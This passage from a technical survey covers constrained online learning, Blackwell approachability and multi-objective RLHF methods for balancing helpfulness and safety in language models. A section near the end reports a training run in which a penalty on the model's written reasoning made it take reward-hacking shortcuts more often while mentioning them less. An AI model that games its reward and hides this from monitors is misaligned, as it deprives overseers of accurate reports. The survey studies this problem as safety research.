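Random errors do much less harm. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Vaneet Aggarwal, September 2026) assumes that the error in each reading averages zero whatever the adversary has chosen. The algorithm keeps a running balance of measured violation, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and penalises violation exponentially more as the balance grows. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and the largest signed violation over any stretch of rounds is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For a million rounds, these are about 1,000 and 3,700, ignoring constants. No algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ can avoid the extra logarithm.

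Noise makes hard violation much more difficult to control, partly because positive errors no longer cancel negative ones. If an agent is always exactly at its limit and the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the apparent breaches add up to about 40,000 over a million rounds, although no breach took place.

The other problem is that two different environments can produce identical readings. Suppose the learner wants to choose as large a number as possible. In the first environment the limit is always 0.5, but the meter's reading is off by 0.3 in a random direction. In the second the meter is exact, but the limit itself moves by 0.3 up or down at random. The possible choices compare as follows:

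| Learner's choice | Regret per round, noisy meter | Hard violation per round, moving limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |

The learner cannot tell which environment it is in, so it cannot keep both numbers below 0.1. Aggarwal proves that even if the noise is Gaussian with a known size, regret and hard violation cannot both be of order $T^{1-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$.

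These positive results do not cover a scorer under attack, because its errors on the requests the adversary chooses need not average to zero. If the scorer overrates safety by 0.02 on those requests, a total violation of 20,000 goes undetected over a million rounds, which is more than five times the $\sqrt{T\log T}$ term.

### Rules that no algorithm can learn

Even with exact scores, a learner may be unable to compete with the best rule in a large class. The cut-off rules from the mentor problem are an example. Suppose each rule labels a request hostile if its risk score is above a cut-off between 0 and 1. In each round, the adversary presents the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, then tosses a coin to decide the label:

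| Round | Risk score | Label | Cut-offs that fit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Benign | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Hostile | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Hostile | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Benign | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The learner has to predict each label before the toss, so it is wrong half the time on average, whatever its method. A cut-off of 0.6 would have been right in all four rounds. However long the game lasts, some cut-off is right in every round, so the learner's regret stays at about one half per round. The adversary does not have to watch the learner, since its choices depend only on the coin.

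The adversary's possible queries form a mistake tree, in which every query has one branch for each label. A class of rules shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class fits all the labels on it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. As *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts, Nick Littlestone proved that this dimension is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when some rule in the class is always right. The dimension is infinite for cut-offs, because every interval of remaining cut-offs has a midpoint that the adversary can query next.

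A class has dimension $k$ if each of its rules flags at most $k$ items. But *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) calls classes with finite dimension "somewhat contrived". If the dimension is infinite, learning is impossible against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every class of rules is finite. A learner can then predict whatever most of the remaining rules predict, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million possible cut-offs, it makes at most 19 mistakes. The same argument is of little use for large networks. With a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the limit is 16 billion mistakes, and the learner would have to take a vote among as many as 2^(16 billion) networks.

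*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks in which each neuron outputs only the sign of its input. An adversary can force unlimited mistakes even if the network has one input and one output neuron. The number of mistakes is finite if every example is at least a fixed margin from the boundaries where the first layer's neurons change sign, but it can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

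If every neuron in every layer has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the limit on mistakes no longer depends on the number of inputs. For a network with two labels and depth $L$, the limit is of order $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about $10^{14}$ mistakes for a margin of 0.1 and a depth of 3. The limit can be much lower if the network's output depends on only a few hidden directions in the input. With two such directions and a first-layer margin of 0.1, it is about 50,000.

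The adversary in the cut-off example must also choose its queries very precisely. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, proved that adding exponentially small random noise to the queries makes cut-offs learnable. That assumption may be fair for sensor readings, but it is less convincing for an attacker who controls every character of a prompt.

### Staying within an unknown limit

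An agent may also have to learn a constraint without ever violating it. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) consider a learner that sees only noisy measurements of the constraint and must satisfy it in every round with high probability.

Suppose a machine can run at any speed $a$ from 0 to 1. Its strain is $fa$ for an unknown number $f$ between 0 and 1, and must never exceed 0.1. The learner knows from the start that speeds up to 0.1 are safe. After some readings, it may know that $f$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. Speeds up to 0.25 are then certainly safe, and speeds up to 0.5 are possibly safe.

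An ordinary no-regret algorithm recommends a speed from the possibly safe range, say 0.5, and the learner scales it down to 0.25. Faster running makes the strain larger relative to the noise, so the next readings reveal more about $f$ and the certainly safe range grows. For this to work in general, the learner needs:

1. an initial set of actions that are safe under every possible constraint;
2. a regression method that predicts the constraint's values accurately over time;
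3. a class of possible constraints with finite eluder dimension, which limits how many times in a row an action's constraint value can remain uncertain despite the earlier readings;
4. a way to turn recommended actions into certainly safe ones that either costs little reward or yields information about the constraint.

Condition 4 can fail even if the others hold. Suppose the only speed known to be safe is 0. The strain there is 0 whatever $f$ is, so the learner finds out nothing about $f$ and has to stay at 0 forever. Sridharan and Yoo prove more generally that if condition 4 fails, no algorithm that is safe in every round can bring its regret per round to zero.

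When the losses and the single constraint are linear in $d$ dimensions and every action within distance $b$ of zero is safe, the algorithm's regret is of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate was $T^{2/3}$. With ten dimensions and $b=0.1$, the new bound is about 0.1 per round over a million rounds. For most other classes, the proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't provide a practical one. With neural networks, the set of actions certain to be safe is hard to compute, because the learner would have to check each action against every network that fits the data.

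If only the total violation has to stay small, the learner can take the recommended actions directly. Condition 4 then becomes unnecessary.

### The last policy instead of the mixture

Training under constraints usually produces a sequence of policies, and the guarantee covers a mixture of them all. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such mixtures are impractical: the developer has to store every policy, and the one drawn for a particular episode may breach the constraints badly. Developers generally deploy the final policy instead.

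Suppose half the assistant's traffic is hostile, and each time the weights change, training picks a new policy that maximises the weighted score. Training then switches between "always open" and "always strict". In the long run, a mixture of all the policies in the sequence meets both floors, but the last policy alone misses one of them no matter when training stops.

Gradient methods change the policy more gradually, but they can also swing back and forth. The adjustable weight on a constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises for as long as the agent violates the constraint, so it is highest when the agent begins to comply. This high multiplier makes the agent too cautious, and the multiplier then falls until the agent violates the constraint again.

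One remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a small reward for randomness. It gives every set of weights a single best policy that changes smoothly with the weights. With weights of 0.1 on the randomness bonus, 0.5 on safety and 0.915 on helpfulness, the assistant's best policy uses strict mode with probability 0.7 and meets both floors. In a test with two actions, Lu and colleagues found that a standard method kept oscillating, while their regularised method converged to the best policy with no violation.

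This method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ policy updates, up to logarithmic factors, to bring both the loss of reward and the violation down to $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about ten million updates, ignoring constants. The result extends to log-linear policies, which choose actions from weighted sums of known features, but only if the approximation error is at most of order $\epsilon^4$. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore requires an approximation error of about 0.0001. Comparable earlier results required the error to be of order $\epsilon^6$, $\epsilon^8$ or even $\epsilon^{16}$.

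Another remedy penalises the square of the violation as well as adjusting the multiplier. On even traffic, the assistant's squared shortfall is zero when it uses strict mode with any probability from 0.625 to 0.75, so the penalty pushes the policy towards a mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the final policy converges for exact tables and log-linear policies. The proof does not cover the neural networks they also tried on simulated control tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, where the method performed about as well as established ones.

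All these last-policy results assume a fixed environment. If an adversary can change the mix of traffic, no single policy meets both of the assistant's floors, so the learner must keep adapting after deployment.

### Multipliers in a changing environment

Continued adaptation can itself cause oscillations. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) studies agents that bid for advertisements and must spend a set budget each day, while traffic and competition follow a daily cycle. The policy learns from a network's estimate of spending, because its training requires an estimate of how spending would change with its actions. The multiplier responds to measured spending. As conditions change, the network's estimate lags behind the measurements.

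If this mismatch varies at twice the natural frequency of the policy and multiplier, it amplifies their oscillations, much as a child pumps a swing by shifting weight twice per cycle. The tolerated mismatch is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's. Convergence theory for these methods usually assumes that the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy. But Baelde found that in three widely used implementations, the multiplier's default step size was 117 to 167 times the policy's. Reducing the ratio from 100 to 1 would allow ten times as much mismatch, but would also slow the response to breaches.

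Experiments with a neural-network agent produced the predicted oscillations at the predicted step-size ratios. The oscillations largely disappeared when the network's estimate followed the changing conditions without a lag. Using the same estimate for both updates removes the source of the resonance, but any bias in the estimate becomes a permanent error. If the network underestimates spending by 2 per cent of the budget, the agent settles at about 2 per cent over budget.

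Making the multiplier also respond directly to the current violation, a common control technique, suppressed most of the oscillations, but most of the reward loss remained. The theory had predicted that the technique would not suppress the oscillations, because its linear approximation ignores the rule that a multiplier cannot be negative.

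## Language models trained toward several goals

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a response that scores 1 point higher than another 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this training.

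A developer with several goals can train a separate reward model for each, so every response gets a vector of scores. This resembles Blackwell's setting. However, Paxton points out that widely used RLHF pipelines are not approachability algorithms and that comparable guarantees for neural policies are an open problem.

### Projecting onto a target set

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, come closest to Blackwell's method. Their target set is

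$$W=\Big\{z\ge0:\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\ge c\Big\},\qquad p\le1,$$

where $z_i$ is the expected score on goal $i$ after the penalty, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $c$ is the required level. The exponent $p$ controls how far a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. With two equally weighted goals, the combined score is:

| Scores on the two goals | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=-\infty$ |
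|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

With $p=1$ the combined score is an ordinary weighted average. With $p=-\infty$ it is the lowest score, so requiring a minimum combined score sets a minimum for each goal. Values in between discourage imbalance but don't prevent it. For example, if $p=0.5$ and the required level is 0.5, a model that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness is acceptable.

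The method adapts the work of Yu and colleagues on games with an opponent to a setting without one. In each iteration, the algorithm sets its weights by projecting the average score vector onto $W$, as in Blackwell's method, and trains a policy on the weighted sum of the scores. After $T$ iterations, it returns an equal mixture of all its policies, as ApproPO does. Xiong and Singh prove that the mixture's distance from the target exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most the sum of two error terms. One comes from the limited number of human comparisons, and more iterations do not reduce it. The other is $2B\sqrt{m/T}$ for $m$ goals with scores between 0 and $B$. With two goals and $B=1$, reducing this term to 0.1 requires training 800 policies.

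The proof assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Xiong and Singh call this assumption "purely theoretical", since real reward models are neural networks. The proof also requires the comparisons to cover the relevant features well.

In another version, the algorithm collects new comparisons as it trains and learns the weights $\alpha_i$ from how often people name each goal as the main difference between two responses. Its error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but the constant depends on $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000.

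The same approach can serve several groups of users who weigh the goals differently. Each group has its own target set, and the algorithm projects onto the overlap of these sets. If no policy can satisfy every group, the guarantee is relative to the policy that comes closest to the overlap.

### The nearly training-free version

Training hundreds of language models would be very expensive, so Xiong and Singh's practical version trains only one policy for each goal. It combines them with an existing method called MOD, which raises each policy's probability for a response to the power of its goal's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 across all responses. Suppose the helpful policy answers a certain request with probability 0.9, the harmless policy answers it with probability 0.2, and both otherwise refuse. With equal weights, the combined policy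 answers with probability 0.6. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, it answers with probability 0.42.

Changing the weights therefore requires only a new estimate of the scores, not new training. But this version averages the weights rather than the scores over the iterations, so the theorem does not cover it. In effect, it searches for one good set of fixed weights. That can work here because the penalty, like entropy regularisation, makes the best policy change gradually as the weights change.

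The experiments started from Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless dialogues. Existing reward models scored harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The algorithm ran for seven iterations and used 100 training samples to estimate the scores. Even under the theorem's assumptions, the bound after seven iterations would be at least 1.07 for two goals, so evidence that the method works here has to come from the experimental results.

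For harmlessness and helpfulness, with $p=0.5$ and a required level of 0.5, the distances from the target were:

| Weights on harmlessness and helpfulness | Projection | Averaged model parameters | MOD with fixed weights | Training directly on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.46 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
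| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.53 |

Projection was best in every row, but the comparison favours it because the methods in the third and fourth columns are designed to achieve a high weighted average rather than this target. With harmlessness and humour, projection and MOD performed almost equally well for three of the five weightings.

The results for separate floors matter more for safety, but they are weaker. With both floors at 0.5, projection scored 0.497 for helpfulness but only 0.034 for harmlessness. Max-min RLHF, which tries to raise the lowest score, did worse on both. With floors of 1.5 for harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two scores was 1.10 for projection and 1.15 for max-min. Neither method met both floors in either test, though the floors may have been impossible to meet.

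### Maximising one score under constraints

A more common approach is to maximise helpfulness while requiring an average safety score of at least zero. An adjustable multiplier on safety enforces this requirement, but it can make training oscillate, as in other constrained problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) stabilises training by anticipating the next update. If the safety shortfall was 0.3 in the last step and is 0.1 now, the method updates the multiplier using $2(0.1)-0.3=-0.1$. The multiplier starts to fall before the shortfall has disappeared, so it is less likely to overshoot.

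They prove that the final policy, not just an average over training, converges to the best policy that meets the constraints. The error shrinks by a constant factor in each step. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every response to every prompt exactly, that some policy meets all constraints with a margin, that the scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every possible response a probability of at least some minimum $p_{\min}$.

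For neural networks, the theory guarantees only that the final policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best one. If the error shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per step, inaccuracies in individual updates can build up by a factor of up to $2/(1-\rho)$, or 200 for $\rho=0.99$. The size of the neighbourhood also depends on $p_{\min}$, which is extremely small for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{450}$ possible 100-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$.

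A small example shows the effect of anticipation. The model chooses between a helpful response with a safety score of −0.7 and an unhelpful one with a score of 0.3, so it can give the helpful response no more than 30 per cent of the time. The standard method kept oscillating around this limit, while the new method settled on it.

Li, Ju and Shroff also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, another seven-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Their method met the safety constraint with competitive helpfulness, while the standard method ended up less safe. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment doesn't establish how much anticipation helps over a well-tuned standard method. They also used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of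 the policy updates in the proof.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest approach is to add together the scores for each goal. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One reward model scores each response from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, with equal weight on all four.

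Because the scores are combined in a weighted sum, high scores on the other measures can make up for a low safety score. However, when Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on prompts written to provoke harmful responses, all four average scores rose for every size. In the seven-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and meaningfulness from 0.72 to 0.75. These scores came from the same reward model used in training, but three people who compared responses to 100 prompts also preferred the trained model in 72 per cent of cases and the original in 10 per cent.

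One variant of the smallest model was trained on a single score that the reward model predicted directly. It became slightly safer, but it refused more often than necessary and its meaningfulness fell by 0.02. Predicting the four scores separately may therefore help even when training uses only their sum. Li, Li and colleagues do not prove that their method converges, and they acknowledge that it does not directly support hard constraints such as a minimum safety score.

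### No adversary chooses the prompts

None of these three methods models an adversary. The theorems for projection and for constrained training assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. The GRPO experiment used hostile prompts, but these amount to an oblivious adversary in online learning terms, because the researchers collected all 7,000 beforehand and nobody adapted them to the model's new weaknesses.

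A policy that met its constraints in training can violate them when traffic changes, as the assistant with two modes shows. If 10 per cent of the training prompts are hostile, always using open mode satisfies both floors, with an average safety surplus of 0.15. If the hostile share rises to 40 per cent after deployment, the same policy falls 0.9 below its safety floor. Training would not have ruled out this policy, because it was acceptable for the distribution the developer supplied.

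### Meeting a constraint by changing the measurement

Training can also improve a model's score without improving the behaviour being scored. This happens because training changes the model in ways that make the scores less accurate, even if no adversary is looking for the scorer's mistakes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly) accidentally also penalised the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.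 In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Suppose the model hacked 20 per cent of its tasks at the start, and the 26 per cent increase reflects the true change. It would then have hacked about 25 per cent at the end, but the share of all tasks with a hack that it openly mentioned would have fallen from 17.8 to 16.0 per cent. A developer who required that share to be at most 17 per cent would have missed the constraint at the start and met it at the end, even though hacking increased.

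Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to approachability methods. When a measurement in the payoff vector falls short, it gains weight, which pushes the model to improve the reading by whatever means training finds. Leaving a measurement out of the vector avoids this pressure and keeps it as an independent check, but the theorem's guarantee then does not cover it.

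### Steering a deployed system

A developer could instead leave the trained models unchanged and use approachability after deployment to choose among a few settings, such as different system prompts, refusal thresholds or models. The assistant with two modes works this way. Each request counts as one round, so a round takes far less computation than in training. A service with a million requests a day would complete the 1,600 rounds that the assistant needed for a distance of 0.1 in under three minutes. The service would still need reliable scores and a good estimate of the payoff table.

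domezsolt, in *Introducing PyBlackwell*, a blog post from May 2026, proposes this use and presents a software library for small approachability problems. In its toy game, a learner chooses among three policies and must average at least 0.45 on both helpfulness and safety. An adversary then picks a benign or hard context, whichever moves the next average furthest from the target. Over 20 runs, the projection algorithm ended with average scores of 0.704 for helpfulness and 0.450 for safety, and its distance from the target was about 0.00001.

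The post compares the projection algorithm with 21 weighted sums of the two scores. The best weighted sum ended 0.15 from the target, and the one with equal weights ended 0.42 away. But each weighted sum settled on a single policy, while the projection algorithm could mix several. The only baselines that mixed policies used all three equally, at random or in rotation, and ended about 0.22 away.

This makes the comparison less informative. In the final state, helpfulness was well above its floor, so only safety had weight, and the projection algorithm looked for the mixture with the best worst-case safety. A weighted sum with all its weight on safety would choose the same mixture if it could mix policies, but in the experiment it picked a single policy and averaged only 0.42 on safety. A fairer test would include the best fixed mixture, which might meet both floors in this game.

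domezsolt found no mature literature on controlling deployed language models this way, and outlines an experiment that had not yet taken place. A defender would mix several settings while facing attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts designed to defeat safety training. There would be floors on correct refusals, helpfulness on benign prompts, the calibration of the refusal classifier and robustness to an attacker held back from development. Because long-run averages can hide individual failures, the post also recommends fixed rules for harms that are never acceptable.

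The closest work from 2026 concerns routers, which send each prompt to one of several language models. *ParetoBandit* (2026) is designed to maximize response quality while keeping average cost under a ceiling, for example half a cent per request, and it adapts when prices or model quality change. It receives quality and cost data only for the model it chose. It steers by a running average, but its constraint is on money, which is much easier to measure than safety.

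*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that maximises a single quality score, with no separate floors for different goals, and can obtain feedback on only $m$ of $T$ prompts. If the feedback includes every model's score, the router's regret is of order $dT/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a prompt. With ten features and feedback on 10,000 prompts, that is about 0.1 per prompt. If there are five models and the feedback includes only the chosen model's score, it rises to about 0.22.

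*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) adds a constraint on a probability and enforces it with a running multiplier. If no policy can achieve the required probability, the regret bound includes a term that grows linearly with the number of rounds. The proof also assumes that each new prompt is independent of earlier events, so it does not cover a user who rewrites a failed attack and tries again.
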